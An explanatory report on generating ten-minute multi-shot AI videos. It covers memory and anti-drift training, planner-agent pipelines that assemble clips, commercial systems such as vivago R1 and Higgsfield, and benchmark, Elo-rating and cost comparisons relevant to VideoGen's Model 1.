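Thirty shots of about ten seconds make five minutes, so these scores do not cover ten-minute videos. Duan and colleagues present one example of that length, a story about a radio operator who helps civilians escape a port city in wartime. They report that the characters remain recognisable and the picture quality stays stable throughout. *JoyAI-Echo* (2026), a later version of the code page, advertises "10+ minutes". The one example, chosen by the developers, shows that the system can make a ten-minute video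 but not how often it succeeds.

Human judges also compared both versions with HappyOyster, a system that generates continuous video and sound directly from a script. They preferred version 1.0's character consistency in 59% of comparisons and HappyOyster's in 28%. For version 1.5, the figures were 25% and 16%, and the judges rated the rest similar. Version 1.5 scored better than version 1.0 on the automatic measures, so its smaller lead may be due to improvements in HappyOyster or different judging.

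joeygambino's *Multishot fixes + automation nodes, and some field notes* describes a bug that accidentally tested the memory. A community add-on stopped saving pictures to memory whenever the user switched off audio memory, and the characters' identity then reset at every shot.

### Training against drift

A memory made from generated shots also stores their mistakes, so the video can still drift. When Guo and colleagues gave their model clean copies of earlier shots, quality fell quickly from one shot to the next. Adding noise to the copies slowed the decline by hiding fine detail, including flaws, but the new shots then resembled the old ones less closely. The researchers settled on noise levels between 100 and 500 on a scale of 0 to 1,000.

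JoyAI-Echo 1.5 learns to generate good shots from flawed memories during distillation, the training stage in which a fast "student" model learns to match a slower "teacher". The student needs only eight steps of noise removal per shot. The software randomly damages the student's stored frames but gives the teacher clean ones, so the student learns to match the teacher's results despite the damage. The team also adjusted the brightness and saturation of the stored frames beforehand, because small shifts in either grew from shot to shot.

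Random damage only imitates the mistakes a model makes, so Duan and colleagues also train on the model's actual output, in two steps. First, the model generates a long sequence chunk by chunk, as it would for a user, and the software records the chunks. Next, the network processes the recorded chunks again in parallel, with its own earlier output as context. The training procedure measures how good the later chunks are and adjusts the network, including the part that encodes earlier chunks, so a mistake in the sixth chunk can change how the network encodes the second.

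During this training, the model uses a few chunks (*S*) from the start of the video and a limited number (*R*) of recent ones, never more than *S* + *R* in total, however long the video becomes.

The published scores for this training come from a sister model that lets a user move through a generated world. A faster version that removes noise in four steps scored 81.0 overall on a navigation test, almost the same as the original's 81.7. But it scored much lower on consistency, the quality that matters most for long stories, at 77.5 compared with 89.8. The continuous examples last only a minute.

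Some apparent drift comes from the surrounding code rather than the model. Users of JoyAI-Echo noticed that lips and speech went out of sync after about ten seconds of a shot. The post *Built a lot on JoyAI-Echo these past weeks* traces the fault to a line of code that assumed 24 frames per second when the video had 25. The error grew by 40 milliseconds every second. With that line corrected, 15-second shots stayed in sync.

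### Choosing what to store

Much of the work published since June 2026 concerns what a fixed-size memory should keep. *UnityShots* points out that old frames become misleading as characters and settings change, while a memory of only the latest shot soon loses a character's original face. Its model has one memory slot tied to the opening shot and another for the end of the previous shot. At each cut, the model updates both slots by an amount that depends on how sharply the picture changes and on the beat of the music.

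Repeated updates to the memory can blur a face or replace it with someone else's. To prevent this, *Memento* trains the model to reconstruct the main subject from memory while it generates the next shot, so the memory has to retain the details that identify a person. *SlotMem* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each character a separate memory and updates it only cautiously. The model finds where a character appears in the picture, then supplies that character's memory only to the tokens for that area. This should help in scenes with several people, where a shared memory can mix their features.

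The order of generation matters too, because if a character first appears small and out of focus, every later shot relies on a poor reference. *GroundShot* (2026) avoids this by first generating the shots most likely to show each character clearly, then putting all the shots in story order at the end.

*CineMem* (October 2026) lets each token retrieve its own selection from memory, whereas earlier methods usually gave all tokens the same stored frames. A token on a sleeve can retrieve the earlier coat, while one in the background retrieves the wallpaper. The examples are 15 seconds long, so they provide little evidence of how well the method works over minutes.

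*REEL* (2026), also from October, trains a separate model to manage the memory by choosing which earlier frames to supply for each shot and which new ones to keep. In the last stage of training, this model works through several shots in a row, and its earlier choices are rewarded if the later shots are good. It needs only a way to give the video model reference images or similar inputs, not access to its internals, so it also works with commercial models such as Seedance 2.0. On one test, it raised consistency between shots by 15% with JoyAI-Echo 1.5 and by 21% with MiniMax-H3, compared with the same models without memory. These figures do not measure how much REEL's choices improve on those of JoyAI-Echo's own planner.

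## Planning a video and assembling it from separate clips

Besides writing the script and choosing which earlier frames to give the video model, a planner can draw the characters with an image model, reject bad clips and join the rest. The video model then only has to make short clips, so the planner's developer does not need to train or own a video model.

Google Research's *Automating coherent long-form video generation*, from September 2026, presents a framework for planning a video and assembling it from separate clips. It draws on four research papers, which cover writing and production, continuity, clip-by-clip generation and correcting faulty clips. The researchers tested each part separately, so their scores do not show how well the parts work together.

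### From a request to a shot list

Suppose a bakery asks for a ten-minute film about its founder, who opens the shop at dawn and sells her last loaf in the evening. It supplies a photograph of her and its logo. Planner systems usually divide such a job among agents, which here means language models that each have instructions for one task and can call other models. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Director*, describe a system whose first agent turns the request into a list of requirements and labels each picture by its role, such as logo or main character. The next steps follow in order:

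1. An agent expands the requirements into a creative brief, with more detail about the audience and the setting.
2. It writes a scene-by-scene script that covers the plot, the characters' actions, the pacing and the transitions.
3. An image model draws any character, prop or place that the customer did not supply. Each character gets clothes that suit the script and a sheet of views from several angles.
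4. The agent expands the script into a storyboard, which gives each shot its action, setting, camera movement and length, and lists who and what appears in it.

Before the storyboard stage, a language model scores the script on criteria such as its opening and coherence. If the score is too low, the software revises the instructions and generates a new script. Redoing text takes far fewer resources than redoing video, and Google warns that small errors in a script often lead to changed characters or broken logic by the final frame.

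The storyboard also has to keep track of what changes. The bakery's shelves should be full at noon and empty in the evening, in what is recognisably the same shop. Mondal, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CANVAS*, handle this with a continuity plan, which records three things for every shot *t*:

C(c, t) = the appearance of character c

L(t) = the location

O(o, t) = the state of object o

In one example, a five-shot video of a museum theft, the plan lists a golden artefact as present in the first three shots, stolen in the fourth and absent in the fifth. HoloCine's model got this kind of change wrong when it showed a glass as empty after it had been filled. If a later scene needs a fireplace, the plan also includes one in the first picture of the room.

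CANVAS then draws a still image for each shot. If a shot continues the previous one, the image model receives the previous image. If the story returns to a known place from a new angle, the model receives a stored picture of that place. CANVAS draws several versions of each image and uses questions based on the plan to pick the most consistent one.

Mondal and colleagues tested the system with parts removed, using a language model to score the results out of five. Average character consistency fell from 4.24 to 2.59 without a fixed picture of each character, and background consistency between neighbouring shots fell from 4.94 to 2.12 without reusing pictures of places. Looking ahead mattered most for props, whose score fell from 4.73 to 3.55 without it. These tests used still images from 20 stories, so they do not cover movement.

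### Generating the clips

*A2RD* (Do, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns a list of scenes into video of up to ten minutes without training any model. It uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the planner and judge, Nano Banana 2 for still images and Veo 3.1 for clips of about eight seconds, so a ten-minute video takes about 75 clips.

The system first creates reference images for the characters and places, then makes the clips in order. Each clip normally starts from the last frame of the one before. The planner decides whether to set the clip's last frame in advance as well. Doing so keeps the clip closer to the references, but the movement between the two frames can look forced. If only the first frame is set, the action develops naturally, but a person who walks in halfway through may have the wrong face. The system sets the last frame when a clip leads into a different place or covers several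 places, and otherwise sets only the first.

For each clip, the planner retrieves earlier frames, the video of the clip being continued, and written notes on the relevant scenes. The notes help bring back details that have been out of view. In one test story, a marathon runner's number, 402, is out of view for about nine scenes. Without the notes, the number was missing when it should have reappeared.

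The system can also resume an interrupted action. In one example, a clip shows a sports car, a dog and a train in turn, and the story returns to the car six scenes later. The software finds the last frame of the car's earlier shot and starts the new clip from that frame.

On one-minute videos, removing the memory lowered narrative coherence from 0.90 to 0.72 and character consistency from 0.74 to 0.51, both scored from 0 to 1. Always fixing the last frame barely changed character consistency but lowered narrative coherence to 0.71, because the story hardly progressed even though the pictures matched.

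### Checking clips and trying again

A long video needs some form of checking because errors add up. Suppose each of 75 clips has a 95% chance of being acceptable, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are acceptable is:

0.95⁷⁵ ≈ 2%

If the software detects every bad clip and regenerates it once, the chance rises to 83%, but if it misses one bad clip in five, the chance is only 40%. How well the software detects bad clips therefore matters almost as much as the quality of the video model.

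A2RD checks the still frames before generating any video. Gemini scores each frame on eight criteria and each clip on ten, including whether the faces match, the physics is plausible and the story has moved forward. One frame passed every other check but showed a parked car facing the wrong way. The system makes three candidates at a time, keeps the best, and either edits it or rewrites the prompt to make three more. It generates at most six images and six videos per clip, and stops early if the average score reaches nine out of ten.

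Generating more candidates helps any system, so Do and colleagues let the competing systems generate the same number. The average consistency of VideoMemory, another clip-by-clip system, rose from 0.65 to 0.71, while A2RD's rose from 0.73 to 0.78. A2RD's narrative coherence also rose, from 0.74 to 0.90.

A fixed list of checks can miss a fault that matters only in one clip. *VQQA* (Song, Pfister and Song, 2026) has a model write new questions for every clip. For the prompt "Three fish swim gracefully in the sea", an obvious question is how many fish there are. A second model scores the answers from 0 to 100, and a third rewrites the prompt to correct the faults. Repeated rewriting can stray from the original prompt, so at the end a model compares all the attempts with that prompt and picks the closest.

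Four rounds of this feedback raised the average score of the video model CogVideoX-5B from 41.9% to 53.5% on a test of how well it combines objects, actions and positions. Choosing the best of five ordinary attempts reached at most 48.7%. The feedback therefore helped more than extra attempts alone, although the test used single short clips.

### Sound, joining and choosing a version

Co-Director makes one voice-over and one music track for the whole film, then joins the clips in storyboard order and lays the sound over them. Using one voice-over keeps the narrator's voice the same across every cut. This method suits an advert with a narrator, but not one in which a bakery's founder talks to a customer on screen, because her speech would have to match her lips in each clip.

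The system then makes the whole film again in other styles. It can choose from three sales strategies, three ways of telling the story and four visual styles, or 36 combinations. A language model scores each finished film and gives separate marks for the three choices, so the software only has to learn about ten options. It picks the next version with a standard formula called UCB1. With marks scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each option's priority is:

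priority = average mark + √(2 ln N / n)

*N* is the number of films so far, and *n* is the number that used this option. The second term is large for options the system has rarely tried, which keeps the system from settling too soon on an option that worked early.

After four versions, Co-Director's best film scored an average of 81.4 out of 100, compared with 75.7 when the system chose styles at random and 63.6 for Veo 3.1 alone. Gemini 3 Pro, which also runs Co-Director, gave these scores. Human viewers saw a smaller difference, rating Co-Director at 3.96 out of 5 and Veo 3.1 at 3.71. The test videos had four shots and lasted 12 seconds. Making four complete versions of a ten-minute film would be far more expensive.

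### Results at five and ten minutes

A2RD, by Do and colleagues, provides the better evidence on length. It used Gemini to compare each clip with earlier ones and flag obvious differences that the story didn't explain. The table shows the average share of clips with no such differences.

| Length of video | Characters | Places | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 96.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 minutes | 90.5% | 84.0% | 91.5% |

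In ten-minute videos, about one clip in six showed an obvious and unexplained change of setting. In one, a wooden table suddenly appeared as a waiter brought coffee. Two rounds of correction did not always remove such errors. The true rate is probably higher, since the judge was designed to ignore subtle changes and sometimes missed a slightly different shirt colour. The ten-minute test also covered only ten stories.

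Seven people rated 40 one-minute stories, giving A2RD an average of 4.68 out of 5 and the best competing system 3.93. A2RD's lowest score was 4.34, for the smoothness of transitions between clips.

All this checking takes time. Do and colleagues allow up to 10 seconds for a call to Gemini, 30 seconds for an image and two minutes for a clip. For 75 clips, their formula gives a maximum of about 10 hours with two rounds of generation per clip, and 15 hours with three. A parallel version prepares all the first and last frames in order, then generates every clip at once and skips the checks on the finished clips. With two rounds of frames, it would take about three hours at most, including only two minutes to generate the clips. Viewers noticed the difference and gave the parallel version 3.71 for transitions.

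### vivago R1

The Chinese company HiDream (智象未来) opened its video agent vivago R1 to users worldwide in September 2026. According to *智象未来上线vivago R1，单次可生成5分钟视频* (于, 2026), a single request can produce up to five minutes of video, which the user can extend through further conversation. A main agent breaks down the user's idea, and other agents handle the script, storyboard, characters, scenes and sound. The system also schedules the work to keep characters, settings and pacing more consistent from shot to shot.

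The user can ask in ordinary language for changes to a character, the plot, the visual style or the sound. R1 can save approved characters and scenes in a library for later projects. This library serves the same purpose as the reference images in Google's system.

HiDream reports that 85% of R1's results are usable, based on its own tests, and 于 notes that no outside results exist for comparison. HiDream has also published CHATS, a set of criteria for judging video agents. At the launch, creators showed several works made with R1, including a film of almost five minutes with several characters and settings, based on the Chinese novel *Journey to the West*.

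### Higgsfield and GPT-6 Astra

Higgsfield, an AI video platform, raised its maximum video length from one minute to ten in October 2026 by adding OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Reports of OpenAI's announcement differ on what the model does. gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) calls it the "extended video backbone" and credits it with keeping far more frames consistent, which would make it part of the video generator. IT之家's *AI长视频时代来临* (2026) reports instead that it lets creative agents call outside tools and handle complex work such as 3D modelling, which Higgsfield uses to keep characters, scenes and details consistent.

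Higgsfield's pages support the second account. In its guide to its games product, Higgsfield assigns coding, reasoning and "multi-step orchestration" to GPT-6 Astra and the creative assets to its own platform. In its ChatGPT plugin guide, it writes that ChatGPT does not generate video on its own and lists Seedance 2.5 and Kling 3 among the models ChatGPT can call.

Higgsfield already worked this way before October. In an earlier OpenAI article, its technology chief, Yerzat Dulat, says that some models are better at precision and others at interpretation, and that "the system routes accordingly". GPT-6 Astra is therefore most likely the planner. If so, the ten-minute limit applies to the assembled video, and the clips can be much shorter.

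IT之家 reports that Higgsfield's team uses the new process to make teaching videos of more than ten minutes for its YouTube channel, which has almost 500,000 subscribers. MindStudio describes a similar job outside Higgsfield, in which GPT-6 Astra split a narration into segments, sent the audio to a tool that generates a talking presenter, and assembled the results in an editing program. It then transcribed the finished video and compared the transcript with the script to catch any words that the editing had cut off. The job took about 50 minutes and would have cost an estimated $60.

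### One model or many clips

Google's tests compare A2RD with other systems that work clip by clip, so they do not show whether a planner produces better continuity than one model that generates all the shots together. Such a model can preserve details that nobody described, like the blue magnet in *HoloCine*. A planner can pass on only what it has stored as text, pictures or video. If its notes do not mention a crack in the bakery's window and no stored frame shows it clearly, the crack will probably disappear. But a written plan can specify that the shelves are now empty, while a model that relies on earlier pictures may fill them again.

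A single shot is easier to edit in a planner system because every clip is stored separately. The user can replace one clip without changing the rest. This works best when a cut separates that clip from the next. If the next clip instead starts from the last frame of the old one, the replacement has to end on the same frame, or the software must regenerate the next clip too. A change to a character's face or clothes affects every clip in which that character appears.

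A single model can also support this kind of editing. Guo and colleagues trained one that can continue from finished shots, so a user can build a story one shot at a time. It can also extend a single shot to a minute, ten seconds at a time.

A planner can also work with a different video model without new training. Do and colleagues replaced Veo in A2RD with two openly available models, LTX-Video and Wan 2.2. With both, character consistency was about 0.7, compared with 0.5 when the same model simply continued from the last frame. But Wan 2.2 could not accept a fixed last frame, so A2RD could not use one of its main controls.

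A company that relies on others' models is bound by those models' limits, prices and rules. Higgsfield's chief executive, Alex Mashrabov, sees an advantage in relying on them. In Sacra's *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*, he argues that model developers can improve their models once a quarter at most, while Higgsfield can change its product every day. But the company also depends on suppliers such as ByteDance, which can sell the same model to Higgsfield's competitors.

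### How Model 1 might work

VideoGen's changelog describes Model 1 as planning a video, then generating and assembling it. "Assembling" suggests joining separate clips, as the company's storyboard tool already did. But the description could equally refer to the service as a whole, with one network generating all the pictures. VideoGen has not published anything that shows which reading is correct.

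The two designs should behave differently in three ways that a user could observe.

| | One network generates the whole video | A planner joins separate clips |
|---|---|---|
| Seams | No reason for faults at regular intervals | Small jumps in movement, colour or sound where clips meet |
| Regenerating one shot | Other shots may change too | Other shots stay identical |
| Waiting time | Rises faster than length if every token draws on every other | Rises in line with length if clips run in order, and much less if they run together |

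A user could look for joins between clips by asking for one continuous shot of a minute or more. In an ordinary multi-shot video, the planner can place every join at a cut, where viewers expect the picture to change. A user could also compare the waiting times for videos of two, five and ten minutes made under similar conditions, but the results could mislead because VideoGen might assign more processors to longer videos or keep users waiting in a queue.

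Being able to regenerate one shot is weaker evidence, since a single model can also keep finished shots fixed while it makes a new one. Model 1 could also combine the two designs, as JoyAI-Echo 1.5 does. A planner would then send each shot to VideoGen's own video model, and users might not be able to tell this from a planner that sends the shots to Seedance or Veo.

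## How long multi-shot videos are tested

Users will judge Model 1 by the finished video, whether it is a single network or a planner that works with other models. The best-known ratings of video models come from blind votes between short clips. These votes are a reasonable guide to the quality of short clips, but they barely reflect the faults that build up over ten minutes, so researchers have designed separate tests for multi-shot video.

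### Blind votes and Elo ratings

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives two models the same prompt and shows the clips to an evaluator, who picks one without knowing which model made which. Its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes several precautions. Evaluators can vote only after each clip has played for at least eight seconds. The company evens out the loudness so that no model wins by being louder. About one comparison in five is a check whose answer nearly everyone agrees on, and the company discards all the votes from a session that fails these checks.

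A rating system then turns thousands of choices into one number per model. If models A and B have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, the standard Elo formula, which comes from chess, gives the share of comparisons that A should win:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%.

Chess software updates Elo ratings after every game by a step whose size someone has to choose. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings of AI models depended heavily on the settings. Artificial Analysis instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which has no such settings, to fit all the votes at once and find the ratings that make those votes most likely. The company reports the result on an Elo scale and fixes one model, Kling 3.0 1080p (Pro), at 1000 points.

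Sand.ai's model offers a worked example. *MAGI-2* gives it an average rating of 1150.3 on Artificial Analysis's boards, compared with 998.5 for the preview version. The difference is 151.8 points, so the expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−151.8 / 400)) ≈ 71%

The 71% assumes the usual divisor of 400. Artificial Analysis does not state its divisor, but the win rates in *AI Video Benchmarks Explained*, a guide to the company's boards, fit 400. The 71% is also only a rough summary, because the averages combine four boards with separate votes and ratings: text-to-video and image-to-video, each with and without sound.

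Ratings from different versions of a leaderboard are not comparable. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis rated HappyHorse-1.1 at 1,106 and Grok Imagine Video 1.5 at 1,111 on its *Image to Video Leaderboard (With Audio)*. By late October, both were about 45 points lower on the company's next leaderboard for the same task. Two unrelated models are unlikely to have got worse by the same amount, so the scale had probably shifted.

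The leading models have very close scores. On that October board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1*, MiniMax H3 in first place was only 19 points ahead of Seedance 2.0 in seventh, so viewers should prefer H3 about 53% of the time. The margins of error were almost as large as the gap. In late November, MAGI-2 tied for first place in image-to-video with 1163, according to Faisal's *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (2026). Among models whose weights anyone can download, MiniMax H3 led in text-to-video with sound at 1159 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*. Utopai X, from a film company, ranked second among all text-to-video models at the end of September with 1150, according to 机器之心's *一家影视公司为什么能做出全球第二的视频模型？* (2026).

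A model's rank also depends on which site runs the vote. HiDream's video model ranked fourth for image-to-video on Artificial Analysis and eighth on Arena, another voting site, according to 智东西's *实测智象视频模型* (2026). IT之家 cautions that Arena's ratings reflect users' preferences and are not an absolute measure of ability.

### What a ten-second clip leaves out

Artificial Analysis tests ten-second clips, a sixtieth of Model 1's maximum length. Some of its prompts ask for several shots with the same characters, and it can publish a separate ranking for these, but a ten-second clip has room for only a few cuts. Models get no credit for being able to generate longer clips. Seedance 2.5 can generate 30-second clips, twice as long as Seedance 2.0 can, but its lead over the older model in October was within the margin of error, and on Arena in mid-November it ranked one place below Seedance 2.0.

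Suppose a ten-minute video consists of 120 five-second shots and therefore has 119 cuts. If the main character survives each cut unchanged 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of surviving all of them is:

0.99¹¹⁹ ≈ 30%

At 99.9% per cut, the chance is about 89%. The second model would be far more useful for telling a story, but a vote on short clips would barely separate the two. A ten-second clip made of two such shots has one cut. If viewers always prefer an unchanged character and otherwise choose at random, the better model wins:

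½ + ½(0.999 − 0.99) = 50.45%

That is worth about 3 Elo points, when the margins of error on the October board were 15 to 19 points in each direction.

Real errors are not independent. A model may handle one face easily and fail repeatedly with another, which would leave more videos with no errors than the calculation predicts. Drift has the opposite effect because it makes errors more likely at later cuts. With A2RD, unexplained changes in characters were almost three times as common per clip at ten minutes as at five. Testers therefore cannot simply extrapolate from the error rate in a short video.

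### Following characters through 50 shots

*EntityBench* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether characters, objects and places stay the same across many cuts. It has 140 scripts with 2,491 shots in total. The 20 hardest scripts have 50 shots each, and a character, object or place can be absent for up to 48 shots before it returns. Four earlier tests in the paper's comparison have maximum story lengths of 6 to 14 shots.

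The test scripts come from existing films and other stories, because language models are poor at planning who should appear when across dozens of shots. Software identified the recurring characters, objects and places in the footage, and a language model rewrote the material as new scripts. The scripts list what should be on screen in each shot. In the hardest ones, 62% of shots show only things the script has already introduced, so the video system has to reproduce their earlier appearance.

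Scoring takes three steps:

1. A detector looks for everything on the shot's list and cuts out the part of the picture that shows it.
2. Google's Gemini compares each cut-out with the written description. For a character, it checks face, hair, clothing and build.
3. If the match is good enough, the software compares that appearance with the same character's appearances in other shots.

The second step prevents a misleading result. A system that drew the same wrong woman in every shot would be perfectly consistent, and one that produced nearly still pictures would also score well. He and colleagues therefore count an incorrect appearance as zero:

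score = (g₁s₁ + g₂s₂ + … + gₙsₙ) / n

Here *n* is the number of appearances to compare, *s* is each appearance's consistency score, and *g* is 1 if the appearance matches the description well enough and 0 otherwise.

The table shows four of the 51 measures. Higher is better on each, and all but picture quality run from 0 to 1.

| System | Picture quality (out of 100) | Faces and bodies match the description | Numerical similarity between shots | Same character, according to Gemini |
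|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityMem | 66.0 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.406 |
| StoryMem | 56.4 | 0.452 | 0.792 | 0.226 |
| HoloCine | 50.0 | 0.349 | 0.751 | 0.228 |
| CineTrans | 68.6 | 0.327 | 0.772 | 0.091 |

CineTrans, which generates all the shots together, made the best-looking pictures but was the worst at showing the right person, and it left out about a fifth of the characters who should have appeared. A viewer who saw one shot at a time would probably rate it highly.

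He and colleagues designed the winning system, EntityMem, by giving StoryMem a separate stored picture of each character and checking those pictures before generating any video. Their test therefore deserves some caution, although they also report that StoryMem was better at keeping objects the same, perhaps because it stores whole frames, which show a prop in its usual setting.

Even the best system kept a character recognisable in well under half of the comparisons, as rated by Gemini. Consistency in existing systems also fell sharply as the gap between a character's appearances grew. Fifty five-second shots last just over four minutes, so the gaps could be much longer in a ten-minute story.

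### Story, film technique and sound

*Multi-Grid Post-Training for Long-Form Multi-Shot Video Generation* (2026) includes a test with 89 stories in five styles, from stop motion to documentary. It checks whether characters, objects and settings stay consistent. It also checks whether every requested event happens and whether the events come in the right order, since a video can look consistent and still tell the wrong story. The test does not require each event to take exactly one shot. This would suit Model 1, because it plans its own shots and a tester cannot know in advance where the cuts will fall.

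*PersonaShot* (2026) concentrates on people, with 16 measures that cover their physical state, their emotions and the way the shots fit together, over about 1,000 segments. For instance, a man soaked by rain in one shot should not be dry in the next unless time has passed. Film-makers keep the camera on one side of an imaginary line between two people who are talking, so that each stays on the same side of the picture and they seem to face each other. Breaking this rule can make a conversation confusing even if both faces are perfect, and no test of single shots can detect the mistake.

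GroundBench, the test that accompanies *GroundShot*, groups its scripts by the difficulty they pose and scores each character or object separately, because a single overall score does not help developers much when their system fails.

HiDream's CHATS is broader. According to 于, it covers five areas: consistency, understanding of what the user wants, completeness of picture and sound, timeline and narrative, and stability of generation. Two of these fill gaps in the research tests. *EntityBench* doesn't measure sound, although a voice that changes halfway through a film is as noticeable as a new face. Stability matters because the quality of successful videos doesn't help a customer who waits for a long video and gets an unusable one. But HiDream based CHATS on its own trials of vivago R1, so it chose the criteria after seeing how its product behaved.

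### Automatic scores and human judges

Software produces most of these scores because people take a long time to watch hundreds of long videos. Early tests such as VBench used small networks, each trained to measure one property, like sharpness or smooth movement. *MSVBench* (2026) reports that researchers later switched to language models that can interpret pictures, to get closer to human perception. Its own test has 20 stories of up to 14 shots, with instructions that specify the characters, action and camera work for every shot.

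The two kinds of software can rank systems differently. In *EntityBench*, StoryMem scores higher than EntityMem on numerical similarity but clearly lower on Gemini's judgement of whether the character is the same, so the two measures cannot both match what viewers would say. The numerical measure uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network not trained to tell people apart, and it may score two different women in similar coats and poses as much alike. Gemini's scores also need careful interpretation, because those for character consistency were nearly equal when He and colleagues compared the two systems episode by episode. Much of EntityMem's lead therefore probably comes from drawing more characters correctly in the first place.

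Scores from language models can also exaggerate differences that people find small, as Gemini's did with Co-Director, or miss small changes, as Gemini's did with A2RD. Automatic scores are therefore more useful for spotting a large difference between two systems than for estimating how many faults a viewer will notice.

Human ratings remain the best check on such scores, but researchers usually collect them for videos of short stories. In *ViMax* (2026), people judge, among other things, whether neighbouring shots and scenes follow each other smoothly and logically. Its 35 stories, written by GPT-5.2, have 8 to 16 shots each, so the longest would last 80 seconds if each shot lasted five seconds.

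### A test for Model 1

As of early December 2026, no rating, benchmark result or hands-on review of Model 1 appears to be public. Artificial Analysis covers only models that are or will be available to everyone through an API, so Model 1 may not qualify while VideoGen has to approve each team before they can use it. Even if it did qualify, its ranking would be based on ten-second clips.

A test of ten-minute videos could use 40 new stories. Each should have at least three characters, including one who leaves for several minutes and returns. Several characters should speak in more than one scene. Each story should also have a place that appears near the beginning and the end, and an object that changes along the way. The prompt should list ten events in order and leave the choice of shots to the model.

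The tester would fix the scoring rules before generating one video of each story with Model 1 and one with JoyAI-Echo 1.5. Researchers can run JoyAI-Echo 1.5 themselves, and it has produced a ten-minute example. Both systems should get the same reference images. The first result has to count, because choosing the best of several attempts would hide failures. A video that stops early or is never produced counts as a failure.

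Two people would then separately watch each video from start to finish and mark every unexplained change in a face, voice, place or object. They would also note which of the ten events were missing or out of order. Other viewers would watch both versions of a story, unlabelled and in random order, and choose the one they preferred. Testing one-minute versions of the same stories as well would show whether errors become more frequent as the video gets longer.

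Forty stories would be enough to reveal a large difference in consistency. If each video has 119 cuts, a system that keeps the main character unchanged at 99% of cuts should produce about 12 videos in which the character never changes, and one that does so at 99.9% should produce about 36. The blind vote is less precise. With one vote per story, Model 1 would have to win at least 27 of the 40 for the result to be unlikely to be due to chance. The ten-minute videos from Model 1 alone would last 400 minutes, so the tester would need a large usage allowance from VideoGen, and each person marking errors would spend almost seven hours watching them.

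## What ten minutes of video costs, and what the free credits buy

VideoGen has not published a price for Model 1, either per minute or in credits. Other companies' published prices for their models give a rough idea of what ten minutes of generated video costs and how much $1 million in free credits might buy.

### Who can get the free credits

Creators, filmmakers and studios can apply for a share of the $1 million. As of early December 2026, VideoGen does not appear to have published how it chooses successful applicants, how much each one gets, when the credits expire or which models they cover.

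The free credits might add to the allowance of video minutes for Model 1, or they might be ordinary credits, which pay for clips from other companies' models. If they are ordinary credits, a creator without access to Model 1 could spend them only on short clips and would have to join these into a longer video.

A creator may also need a paid subscription. According to *Credits and usage overview*, a help page by VideoGen's chief executive, Koenig, customers need the Pro plan to generate video clips at any quality. VideoGen has not said whether recipients of free credits are exempt.

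VideoGen also hasn't announced who owns videos made with the free credits. In April 2026, its *Choose a plan that's right for you* promised "full commercial use rights" with every paid plan. Those rights let a customer sell a video or use it in an advert, but don't necessarily make the customer its owner. Applicants would also want to know whether VideoGen can show their films in its own marketing.

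VideoGen previously offered $1,000 in free API credits as a deal for Y Combinator's network, in its launch post on the investor's site. At that amount per creator, the current pool would cover 1,000 people. Divided among the more than five million creators and teams that VideoGen counts as its audience, it would come to less than 20 cents each.

### What VideoGen charges for ordinary clips

VideoGen's *Credit rate card* sets one price per second for each quality tier, whichever model makes the clip. It has no separate price for Model 1. If VideoGen charged for Model 1 at the same rates, ten minutes would cost between 6,000 and 120,000 credits:

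| | Low | Standard | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits per second | 10 | 20 | 100 | 200 |
| 30 seconds | 300 | 600 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Ten minutes | 6,000 | 12,000 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Customers can buy packs of 2,000 to 100,000 credits, and one ten-minute video at the Max rate would use more than the largest pack. Team members share one balance, which an administrator can set to refill automatically when it runs low, so a single long video could trigger a purchase.

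Koenig explains that the dollar price of a credit pack appears only on the purchase screen. Customers who can see that price can use it to compare VideoGen with other services. VideoGen's Max tier costs the same as Wan3.0 if a credit costs a tenth of a cent.

Planning a video costs very little at these rates. VideoGen charges for its assistant by the token, which in text is a piece of a word, and 5,000 tokens of writing cost the same as one second of video at every tier. Having the assistant rewrite a 5,000-token script ten times would therefore cost as much as ten seconds of video. Exporting a video is free up to 1080p, and a 4K export costs 2 credits per second, or 1,200 for ten minutes.

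VideoGen has three paid plans: Pro, Business and Enterprise. According to Hoang's *How to Upgrade from Free to a Paid VideoGen Plan*, all three include AI video generation and differ mainly in usage limits and support. In April, Pro cost $12 a month and Business $74, and only Business and Enterprise included generated clips. VideoGen has not listed Model 1 in any plan.

At that time, VideoGen also advertised an average cost of less than $1 per video, compared with $100 to $1,000 or more per minute for traditional production. That average made sense for a service that mostly edited stock footage, but at Wan3.0's list price, $1 buys five seconds of generated video.

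### Ten minutes at other companies' prices

Alibaba charges $6 for a 30-second clip at 1080p, according to gen-ai.news' *Alibaba's Wan3.0 generates AI videos up to 30 seconds long* (2026). Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so the footage would cost:

(600 / 30) × $6 = 20 × $6 = $120

Sand.ai's list price for MAGI-2 is 0.5 yuan per second at the same resolution, as 智东西 reports in *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026). This gives:

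600 × 0.5 yuan = 300 yuan

Ten minutes of MAGI-2 video costs about 300 yuan, or about $43 at seven yuan to the dollar. 智东西 puts MAGI-2's price at about a tenth of Seedance 2.5's for the same resolution, so ten minutes with Seedance would cost about 3,000 yuan.

Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash costs $0.07 per second at 720p, 30% less than its predecessor, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). Ten minutes at that rate costs $42, which is close to MAGI-2's price, but a 1080p frame has 2.25 times as many pixels as a 720p one.

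| Model | Resolution | Longest clip | Clips needed | Ten minutes of footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | 720p | 15 seconds | 40 | $42 |
| MAGI-2 | 1080p | 30 seconds | 20 | 300 yuan (about $43) |
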